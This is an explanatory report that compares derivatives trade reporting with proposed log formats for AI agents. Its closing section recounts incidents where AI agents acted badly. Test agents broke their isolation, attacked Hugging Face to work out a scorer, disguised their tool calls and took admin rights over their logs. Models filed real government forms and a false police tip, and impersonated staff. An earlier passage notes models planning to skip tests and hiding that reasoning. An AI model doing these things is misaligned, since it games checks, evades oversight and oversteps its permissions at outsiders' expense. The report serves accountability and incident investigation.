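After Archegos defaulted, ESMA searched the EU data and found hundreds of the firm's trades with eight counterparties from six banking groups. Archegos's exposure through EU banks had grown by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Five shares made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. Its position in one of them was 35 times as large on 17 March as in August 2020. Daily valuations in the records showed that the swaps' value peaked on 23 March and turned negative within three days.

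This is much better than in 2013, when CFTC staff could not find the London Whale's position. But the EU data covered only some of Archegos's positions. Most of the trades that firms had reported in the EU before 2021 were with UK banks, which left the data after Brexit, just as Archegos began to grow fastest. In the EU records, its position in one stock shortly before the default was a little over 3% of the shares available for trading. The US securities regulator later reported that Archegos had held more than half of the shares of five companies, counting its swaps. Someone would have had to combine EU, UK and US records to see positions that large, and the US records did not yet exist.

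### From explanation to warning

ESMA published its study in May 2022, almost 14 months after the default. It was an ex-post analysis, as the Central Bank of Ireland called it in *ESMA publishes ex-post analysis of derivatives risks in Archegos* (2022), so ESMA already knew which firm to look up, which shares mattered and when the trouble began. A supervisor in February 2021 would have had to pick Archegos out of all the firms in the database.

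That is harder because many harmless firms also take large positions. Suppose a supervisor asks for an alert whenever a firm's largest share position triples within two months. If 10,000 firms trade such swaps and 2% of them set off the alert for ordinary reasons, the supervisor gets 200 false alarms. An extra condition, such as a minimum position of €1 billion, might reduce the list to a handful. ESMA could test this by running a fixed rule on older data and counting how many firms it flagged besides Archegos. Its study followed only Archegos, so it shows that the signs were in the data but not how many other firms showed the same signs.

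A warning also has to reach someone who can act. The banks could have demanded larger deposits, but each would have needed to know about Archegos's similar positions at other banks. The Risk.net article *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022) reports that only supervisors could see records for individual firms, and that banks' risk officers doubted the data would prevent a repeat. Even in its study, ESMA gave percentages instead of amounts and did not name the shares, because the law keeps the reports confidential.

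The UK pension fund crisis of September 2022 came from a risk that researchers had already measured. Many British pension funds had used swaps and borrowed against government bonds to protect themselves against falling interest rates. Abad and colleagues had found, for the whole EU, that such positions lose value when rates rise. Rates jumped after the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the funds had to provide more collateral within days. They sold government bonds to raise cash, which drove rates higher, until the Bank of England began buying bonds.

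Derivatives records can help a supervisor estimate how much a pension fund would lose on its swaps if rates rose by one percentage point. But they leave out borrowing against bonds, which firms report under other rules, and the cash a fund has available. Without this information, a supervisor cannot tell which funds would have to sell assets.

The data were more useful in the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. When gas and electricity prices rose sharply, energy companies faced sudden demands for collateral on their derivatives. According to ESMA, authorities monitored these markets almost daily. They already knew which products and companies to watch, so they did not need a rule to identify an unknown firm, and they could ask a company about any figure that looked wrong.

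ESMA (2023) also lists routine uses, such as writing regular risk reports, studying carbon markets and publishing prices for credit default swaps, but it has also said that limited data quality remains a significant impediment at the European Central Bank. A supervisor can follow one company's gas contracts even if a tenth of all records in the database lack a valuation, but a central bank studying how losses would spread needs the exposures of thousands of firms at once, and a few wrong amounts can change the result.

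### What firms and authorities pay

EU firms report trades under three overlapping laws. EMIR covers derivatives. MiFIR covers securities and many derivatives, mainly to help supervisors detect insider trading and market manipulation. SFTR covers loans of securities and similar deals. A bank that trades a derivative on an exchange may have to report the trade under both EMIR and MiFIR, in different formats and through different channels.

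ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) puts the cost to firms of all three laws at between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year, but gives no separate figure for derivatives reporting. The estimate starts from a voluntary Deloitte survey of 30 organisations, including banks, investment funds, non-financial companies and repositories. Each estimated its current costs, the cost of changing to a single system and its costs afterwards.

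ESMA estimated the cost to the whole market from 30 organisations by calculating a cost per record and multiplying it by the number of records firms had sent. It did this in three ways, each giving different weights to the types of organisation.

| Weight given to each type | Current cost per year | One-off cost of the change | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of all reporting organisations | €1.6 billion | €1.5 billion | €351 million (22%) |
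| Fixed shares from the survey | €1.0 billion | €0.9 billion | €253 million (24%) |
| No weighting | €4.2 billion | €3.6 billion | €1.0 billion (24%) |

The cost per record is an unreliable basis for estimating total costs because it varies so much with the size of the organisation. Suppose a bank spends €12 million to send 100 million records, or 12 cents each, and a small company spends €100,000 to send 10,000 records, or €10 each. Another 10 million records would then cost €1.2 million at the bank's rate and €100 million at the company's. The total therefore depends heavily on which organisations answered the survey and how ESMA combined their answers.

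ESMA finds it encouraging that all three methods estimate similar percentage savings and show the cost of the change being recovered after three or four years. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all three methods scale up the same 30 sets of answers. If those organisations were too optimistic about the new system, all three estimates are too optimistic as well. The organisations also had to estimate the costs of a system that nobody had yet designed.

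Much of the saving comes from investment funds, insurers and similar firms, which on average expected their annual costs to fall by 63%, from €6.3 million to €2.3 million. Banks and investment firms expected a fall of 20%, and non-financial companies only 4%. At that rate, non-financial companies would recover about 30% of their initial costs in ten years. ESMA believes this understates their benefit, because some could not separate the cost of EU reporting from other compliance work. With 30 participants spread over several groups, a few unusual answers could change any of these averages.

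As a check, ESMA cites an earlier European Commission study, which put compliance costs at €0.8 billion a year using the median and €3.5 billion using the mean. That study covered more activities but left out SFTR, and its range is so wide that almost any plausible estimate would fall within it.

Eighteen national authorities, the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board reported total running costs of about €19 million a year for the three laws. Six of these respondents accounted for almost 72% of the total. Firms therefore spend roughly 50 to 220 times as much on producing the reports as these authorities spend on handling them. The figures do not cover every EU authority, and some may have left out analysts who use the data for other work. Still, the gap is so large that a modest increase in what authorities spend on analysis would add very little to the total cost.

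### One report instead of three

ESMA recommends a single set of modular reporting templates for all three laws, so that a firm would report each trade once. A report of an exchange-traded derivative might contain one module with the contract's terms, another with its current value, and a third with the details needed to investigate market abuse. Each authority would take the modules it needed.

Such a system would address two of the main causes of cost that firms named. One is duplicate reporting, and the other is that lawmakers revise the three laws at different times, so firms are almost always changing some part of their software. For the largest reporting firms, these changes cost about as much as running the systems. ESMA concludes that costs depend more on the design of the rules than on the volume of data.

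ESMA has not decided who would collect and store the data. National authorities could continue to do both, an EU body could store what national authorities collect, or a single EU hub could do both. Authorities told ESMA that a hub might improve consistency but could also cause delays and create a large target for hackers. They wanted unrestricted access to the raw reports, including cancelled and updated ones. On average, they expected their running costs to fall by 9% to 11% after a substantial initial expense.

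### Whether both parties should still report

Firms also named dual-sided reporting as one of their three main costs, and for non-financial companies it was the largest. The firms said reconciliation costs more than sending the second report. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of organisations required to report but less than 10% of reported trades, so relieving them would help many firms while affecting few records.

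ESMA nevertheless rejected a full switch to single-sided reporting, because supervisors would lose an independent check on each trade. It proposes instead that financial firms report for both sides when they trade with non-financial companies, and be legally responsible for both reports. This arrangement already applies to companies with small derivatives positions. If the furniture maker in the freight example bought dollars forward from its bank, the bank would send both reports, and the furniture maker would only have to supply details the bank could not be expected to know.

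That reason also counts against ESMA's own proposal, because two reports from the same bank are not independent and will match even when both are wrong. The proposal keeps information about both parties, such as the company's identity and sector. The parties would also still have a separate duty to compare their portfolios, but that comparison checks their own books, not the reports.

The harder choice is how to treat trades between two financial firms, such as the swap between the bank in Paris and the insurer in Munich. These firms account for most of the trades, and an independent second report is most valuable where the exposures are largest. ESMA would make the "most sophisticated" party report, in principle, and leave the details to later rules. It has no reliable estimate of the savings, because the survey did not collect enough data on the running costs of a system that changed only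 dual-sided reporting.

Brazil avoids part of the problem by taking reports from a central system that already holds the legal form of the trade, according to the FSB's 2015 review. Nobody has to retype the terms, so there is less to reconcile. This works only where parties make their contracts through a common system.

### Relief before 2031

Delegated reporting is the first of eight measures ESMA wants to introduce before the new system. Another would let a corporate group claim its exemption for internal trades by notifying the EU once instead of notifying each national authority. Both measures need new legislation.

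Some of the other measures are simpler. ESMA plans to relax the reconciliation of the index name, a free-text field where one firm may write "Euribor" and the other "EURIBOR 3M". It also wants to simplify the rules for telling supervisors about significant errors. Firms say the notifications themselves cost little, but they have to assess and document every possible error to decide whether it is serious enough to report. A clearer threshold could reduce that work, but if ESMA set it too high, supervisors would not hear about some serious errors.

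The remaining measures concern the other two laws. Under MiFIR, for example, firms would normally correct reports from the past three years instead of five, and supervisors would stop pursuing errors in a few optional fields they do not use.

The full system will take much longer. ESMA's timetable assumes that lawmakers finish the necessary changes by mid-2028, which ESMA calls optimistic. It would then complete the templates by mid-2029 and the authorities' software by mid-2030, and firms would have 12 to 18 months to prepare. In the second half of 2031, more than 17 years after the first EU derivatives reports, firms would start reporting their data only once.

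## 2023 to 2026: proposals for recording what agents do

Derivatives regulators required reporting first and agreed on common formats later. For AI agents, researchers and companies have proposed identifiers and log formats before most legal duties to keep logs take effect.

### The case for visibility

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and co-authors, was an early argument for such records. It discusses three ways for outsiders to learn where agents operate, what they do and who uses them: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In the freight order, C could learn from an identifier that an agent had requested the payment, monitoring could stop the payment, and a log could help the manager explain it on Monday. The paper also discusses the risks to privacy and of concentrated power, since whoever held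 all this information would learn a great deal about users.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and others proposed an identifier for each running copy of a system. B's booking agent may serve fifty customers at once, so C can't tell from "B's agent" which run requested the money. The paper suggested that companies that let AI systems make payments could encourage the use of identifiers. MiFID II promoted LEIs in a similar way, by barring investment firms from trading for clients that had none. But MiFID II bound every investment firm in the EU, whereas if C alone refused payments from unidentified agents, B could switch to a less strict payment service.

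*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and co-authors, extended the idea to shared systems outside any one agent. These systems would trace actions to the people responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

Ezell and colleagues worked out what an investigator would need after something goes wrong. They sort causes into three groups, and the €2,400 charge could have come from any of them. B might have changed the software around its model, so that the agent no longer received the customer's price limit. A price database might have returned an old price. Or the agent might have had the right limit and price and still booked the express service.

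With only a list of actions, an investigator cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also need the exact versions of the model and the surrounding software, a record of recent changes to both, and details of each tool, such as its version, its error messages and what it contained before and after the agent used it. To rerun the case, they also need the original settings, including the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in a model's output.

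The model's reasoning trace may help. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the trace contained a plan to skip the tests that the agent's code was supposed to pass. But a trace without such reasoning doesn't prove that the agent did nothing wrong. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which developers penalised models for such reasoning, and the models learned to leave it out while still behaving badly.

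Companies may also delete the evidence too soon. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers could arrange for Anthropic to store nothing. If the furniture maker disputed the charge after six weeks, the reasoning trace might already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

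### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. These systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must help people notice when a system may have become risky or changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation.

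Article 19 covers the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The 2024 version of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. Other laws may require longer storage, especially in financial services. Authorities can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

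appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out that the Act does not specify which data most systems should record. The Act gives a specific list only for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. These must record when each use starts and ends, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's guide gives much the same list as a minimum for every high-risk system. Two companies could therefore log different data under the same article and both believe they had complied.

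The logging duties in these articles might not apply to A, B or C in the freight order, because booking a lorry is probably not a high-risk use. Even if they did apply, each company would have to keep only the logs under its own control. The articles don't require the companies to use a shared action identifier or to join their records.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), less than a week before the original date. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

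Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The first official standard for the Act appeared that month and covers quality management. Companies that follow such a standard are legally presumed to comply, but no standard for logging existed by then.

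The EU chose to delay, whereas the CFTC started on time in 2012 without a standard format, and dealers sent it data in more than 70 formats. The delay will help only if a logging standard arrives well before December 2027, because companies are building their own logging software in the meantime. The delay may also leave some agent actions unrecorded, a problem that the CFTC avoided.

### Who is writing the formats

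OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, already gives programmers a common way to follow a request through many programs. The whole request has one code, called a trace ID, and each step carries its own code and the code of the step that led to it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for the model, the agent and the tool. In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so the names could change.

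OpenTelemetry helps engineers find faults and slow steps, which requires fewer records than an investigation does. Companies often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A 1% sample is enough to show that a payment service has become slow, but it will probably not include the payment that A disputes.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging events in AI systems in general. It was still a draft in 2025.

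Three proposals specifically for agents are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless renewed and carries no IETF endorsement.

- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define a format for a whole session, with messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. It seems to suit programming agents best, because it has fields for code files and the lines that an agent changed. The February version expired in August.
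- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe how users, agents and outside services could each keep records and link them. They work at the telecoms company Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. Their field names are placeholders, and the May version expired in November.
- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a stricter format with 12 mandatory fields. The current version dates from August.

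The first two proposals are partly compatible, since Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using the conversation format for dialogue between users and agents. Sharif's draft is a competing design. Its legal claims need checking because it places the six-month storage rule in Article 12 instead of Article 19, describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes, and gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules, although their postponement had already become law.

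Microsoft has written a format, the *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, for its Agent Governance Toolkit, software that checks agents' actions against a company's policies. The specification is also a draft, but it comes with working code.

### One payment in two formats

In the freight order, B's agent asks C's service to take €2,400 from A's account. The table shows how B could record this tool call in two of the formats. The values are invented.

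| Information | Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-07T14:05:09Z | 2026-10-07T14:05:09.412Z |
| Who acted | Agent "b-booking" | Agent "urn:agent:booking.b.example" |
| On whose behalf | User "a-manager-17" | No field |
| Delegation chain | a-manager-17, a-logistics, b-booking | No field in this record |
| Permission | "payments.create", until 15:00 | "api_key", the method of access only |
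| Tool | Service "payments.c.example", operation "charge" | Tool "charge" at "payments.c.example" |
| Amount and account | No field in the example | A 64-character code calculated from them |
| Result | No field in the example | "success" |
| Wider task | A trace code that A, B and C share | A code for B's own session |
| Earlier record | The event that prompted the payment | The record just before it in the log |

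Neither record shows the disputed amount, €2,400. To protect privacy, Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs and replaces them with a hash, a short code calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can work out the text from the hash. If C still has the original request, an investigator can hash it and check whether it matches the hash in B's log.

This matching is very crude because one hash covers all the parameters. If B's log records "2400" and C's records "2400.00", the hashes differ as completely as if C had charged twice the price. Trade repositories could tell two firms which field disagreed. Hashing simple data also protects privacy less well than it seems, because someone who knows everything but the amount can find it by trying every value from €0.01 to €10,000, which takes only a million calculations.

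Sharif's format has an optional field for the estimated cost of an action, with an amount and a currency. But the examples given of what it covers are computing, requests to other programs, and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. One company might enter €2,400 and another the few cents its agent cost to run. The definition would allow both, which is the same weakness the "buyer" field had in early swap reports.

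### What gets lost in translation

A program could convert the time, the agent and the tool from one format to the other. Several other things would not survive:

- **The manager and the permission.** Sharif's tool-call record has no standard place for the person who gave the order or the scope of the authority. A separate delegation record names the next agent, but someone has to collect these records from each company to rebuild the chain.
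- **The result.** The Kuehlewind and Birkholz example has no outcome field, so a converter would have to invent one or drop the information that the payment succeeded.
- **The reason for the action.** Suppose B's agent receives A's acceptance, checks the price of diesel and then requests the payment. In the first format, the payment points back to the acceptance that prompted it. In Sharif's, it points to the diesel check, simply because that came just before. A converter that copied one link into the other would give the wrong cause.
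- **The level of trust.** Sharif requires a rating from L0 to L4 for how well the agent has proved its identity. The other record contains no such rating.
- **Proof that nobody changed the record.** A hash or digital signature covers the exact original text. After conversion, it no longer fits the new text, so an investigator needs the original as well.

The conversation format from Birkholz and colleagues instead keeps the full input and output of each tool call, so an investigator could read the €2,400 directly. A program can convert this record into one with hashes but cannot convert it back.

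Even the full record might be hard to compare with another company's. The format lets a tool's input have any structure, so B could record the price in euros and C in cents, and both records would be valid. The draft is also inconsistent about whether a numeric timestamp counts seconds since 1970, as in one passage, or milliseconds, as in the definition. A program that expects milliseconds would read 1,788,000,000 as a date in January 1970 instead of August 2026. A second team would quickly find such an error when it tried to read the first team's files.

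### How the formats compare

| Format | Deployer's legal identity | Model version | Delegated authority | Identifier across organisations | Outcome | Protection against alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | No | Model name | No | Trace ID, if each company passes it on | Errors | No |
| Microsoft | No | No field in the audit entry | Approver only, optional | Trace ID, optional | Optional, "success" by default | Hash chain over some fields |
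| Sharif | No | Optional | Separate delegation records | No dedicated field | Required, five allowed values | Hash chain, optional signature |
| Birkholz and colleagues | No | Required | No | No dedicated field | Optional, free text | Optional signature |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | No fixed format | No | Yes | Trace code | Not in the example | Optional signature and public log |

No format has a required field for the deployer's legal identity. An agent's code may contain a company's web address, but the address does not identify which company in a group is responsible. Derivatives reports had a similar weakness before the Legal Entity Identifier was introduced.

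Microsoft's default value for the outcome is a more serious fault than an empty field, because if a program never enters the result of a payment, the record shows a success. Readers could at least see that data was missing from the empty fields O'Malia complained about in 2013.

Only OpenTelemetry, Microsoft, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz provide a code that could connect the logs of A, B and C, and it works only if each company passes it on. Companies may have good reasons not to, because C can learn from a trace code that a payment is part of a larger task, and can use the code to connect other requests from the same task. C can also learn from the delegation chain who else took part. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company could replace the chain with a meaningless code when a request leaves its systems, and keep its own record of what the code stands for. An investigator with access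 to that record could still join the logs. The FSB's proposed pseudonyms for firms had a similar purpose.

### Protection against changed records

Sharif and Microsoft both use a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the record before it. Suppose B's log has three records, for the offer, the acceptance and the payment. If someone changes the price in the offer, the offer's hash will no longer match the one stored in the acceptance record, which a simple program can detect.

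The chain does not stop B from rewriting the whole log. B can change the offer, calculate its new hash, put that in the acceptance, and update every later record the same way. To detect this, someone outside B needs an earlier copy of at least the final hash. Sharif therefore recommends storing it in a separate system that allows no changes. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records in a transparency log, which only allows additions and issues a receipt for each entry.

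In Microsoft's draft, the chain covers the action, its time and its outcome, but not the person who approved it, the hash of the parameters or the trace ID, which are among the fields an investigator would most want to trust. Someone could replace the approver's code and the chain would still look intact. Microsoft warns in the draft against relying on the approver and parameter fields to detect tampering, and plans to cover them in version 1.1.

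Records can also go missing without any tampering. By default, Microsoft's toolkit holds up to 1,024 events in a queue before it sends them to storage, and discards the oldest when the queue is full. If storage is unavailable for a minute and a system produces 20 events a second, 1,200 events arrive and 176 are lost. Microsoft chose this design so that logging never slows the agent down. That is sensible for routine events, but a missing payment record could matter more than a short delay.

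Sharif makes the opposite choice for payments by high-risk systems. The software must write one record of the decision to allow the payment before making it, and another of the result afterwards. If the agent crashes in between, the first record still shows that it was about to pay. But a record dated before the payment proves little by itself, because B controls its own clock. An outside timestamp service can confirm when the record existed.

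Sharif, like Kuehlewind and Birkholz, prefers that something other than the agent write or store the records. This helps if the agent might alter its own log, but a recorder that B operates does not protect A from B. Kuehlewind and Birkholz rely on C's separate record for that protection, and admit that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

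### Whose agent, and with whose permission

An entry such as "b-booking" is useful only if someone can find out who runs that agent and check that the request came from it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) say in *Who Governs the Machine?* that software identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. Many programs authenticate with an API key, a fixed code that works like a password. If a thief uses a copy of B's key, C's log will show a normal request from B's agent.

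In 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence at NIST, the US standards agency, started a project on the identity and authorization of AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka take this as a sign that US standards will follow.

Companies have moved faster. In April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how others should authenticate. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that these handoffs still lack a verifiable record of who is accountable. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can verify that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not which customer the agent was working for.

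Kuehlewind and Birkholz want to build delegation on OAuth, the system behind "log in with Google" buttons. OAuth lets a user give a program a token, a digital pass that allows certain actions for a limited time. The token can identify both the agent and the person it acts for. A permission such as "payments.create" would not have prevented the €2,400 charge, because it doesn't specify an amount. One of the OAuth extensions they list can include details such as the amount. If A's token had carried the €2,000 limit through to C, C's software could have refused the payment, and its log would have shown the reason.

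### Who uses the formats

There is little public evidence that companies use any of these formats to exchange agent logs. Sharif credits independent implementers with prompting several changes in the second version, so a few people have probably tried it. Birkholz and colleagues designed their format to accept records from several existing agents, but say they have not yet tested the part about code files on real sessions. Microsoft's working code shows that a program can produce records in Microsoft's format, but does not show that another company can interpret them.

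Identity tools seem further along than shared logs, perhaps because they are useful immediately. A website that checks signatures can block impostors the same day. A company that adopts a common log format gains little until its partners adopt it too, and it may never need the combined record. Banks were in a similar position with trade reports, and began producing them when the law required it.

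## 2025 to 2026: agent incidents that crossed organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the following months, other developers and testers disclosed that their agents had also acted on outsiders' systems without permission. The investigators had much the same problem as the manager in the freight order, because no single organisation held all the records.

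### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

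Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI said a few days later that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their logs, but a server's log doesn't contain an intruder's instructions or reasoning, which in this case OpenAI had. OpenAI also reported a previously unknown flaw to a third organisation, the vendor of a program that OpenAI ran internally, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

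METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices, together with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days there over three visits. They relied mainly on the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

They joined the two sources by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, much as a trade repository pairs reports. To check how complete the transcripts were, they looked for the action that had written each of 100 random messages. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity because of gaps within them.

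On its first two visits, METR had a much less complete set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and found 1,196 transcripts. This simpler rule worked better because it didn't require anyone to know in advance what an important transcript looked like.

Basic fields also caused trouble. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The agents had also chosen their own names. METR first thought that "PHASEONE" meant a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents had used versions of it. A timestamp and a unique agent code on every action would have prevented both problems.

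Some of the records were unreliable because the agents had tampered with them. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately disguised, though the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting a message, but could not rule out that one had. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

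Another weakness was that METR gave much of the analysis to agents, because most transcripts were far too long for three people to read. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time.

METR did not know why many agents stopped early on 12 July, and its agreed scope excluded a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Both of its main sources came from OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. Comparing OpenAI's records with the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's logs would be a stronger test, because an agent would have had to alter both companies' logs to hide an action.

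The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that also look for causes in a model's training. METR accepts that the investigations could take weeks or months.

### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a department official who dated one application to May and 19 to August. The department processed none of them, and the official said its systems had not been compromised.

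Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September and contacted the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application. Neither side has said that the department noticed anything unusual before then. An agent's incomplete form may have looked to staff like one from a person. A code that identified the sender as an agent would have let the department search its own records.

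Outsiders had to combine several accounts to learn even these details. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, but does not name the organisations. Anthropic says it withheld the names because they could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because the organisations had asked it to. The State Department provided the number of applications and their dates.

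In another case that Anthropic disclosed at the same time, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Hoefer counts at least three separate clocks in this case. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would cover only the last few days of the delay.

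Developers can also overlook incidents in their own logs. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while preparing records for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found no other incidents as serious.

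An outside request exposed a gap that Anthropic's own search had missed. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for.

### Finding the operator

In October 2026, agents from the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events during an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The agents reached no private data. Trajectory Labs published its own account.

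With an account from each side, readers can compare what reached the website with what the tester says its agents were doing. But these are written accounts rather than logs, and each organisation decided what to include. The impersonation also shows why a log should record more than the name a visitor gives. If an agent writes to a website as "Anna from research" and the log stores only that name, the message will be recorded as Anna's.

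A platform may be the only organisation that can reach everyone affected by an incident. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted maliciously on the software platform GitHub. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. GitHub was well placed to do this because it runs the users' accounts.

Sometimes nobody comes forward to say an agent was theirs. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the public records of a web security service. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. They linked some of the activity to groups of agents that others had traced to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*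 lists the model and operator as unknown in a different case, a search of historical newspapers. Supervisors had a similar problem identifying the parties to swaps before firms had LEIs, although at least one party to each swap had identified itself.

### Who has to report what

Most reporting laws place the duty on the company that develops the AI. The table compares the main rules in the EU and the US.

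| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Contents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | A first report may be incomplete | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
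| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response, root cause | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it arose from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services, or an emergency authority for imminent danger |
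| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description | DIGIT, a new state office |
| White House task force | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Not yet specified | The federal government, those affected and the public |
| Guidance from NIST and two US security agencies | A "control incident" or near miss | None, because the guidance is voluntary | Preserved evidence, reconstruction of the agent's actions, root cause | NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA |

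Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). The Act's logging duties start only in December 2027 or later, so for more than a year a company may have to report a serious incident even though the Act did not require it to keep the logs that would explain the incident.

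California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. That conclusion is understandable, because most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident requires death, bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in is not known to have caused any of these.

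Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their actions. However, the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the law excludes tests that a developer designed to provoke such behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not apply, but the catastrophic risk would still be hard to prove. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in California's law, or the nearly identical ones in New York and Illinois.

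OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms that the break-in may not have caused. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but its guidance isn't binding.

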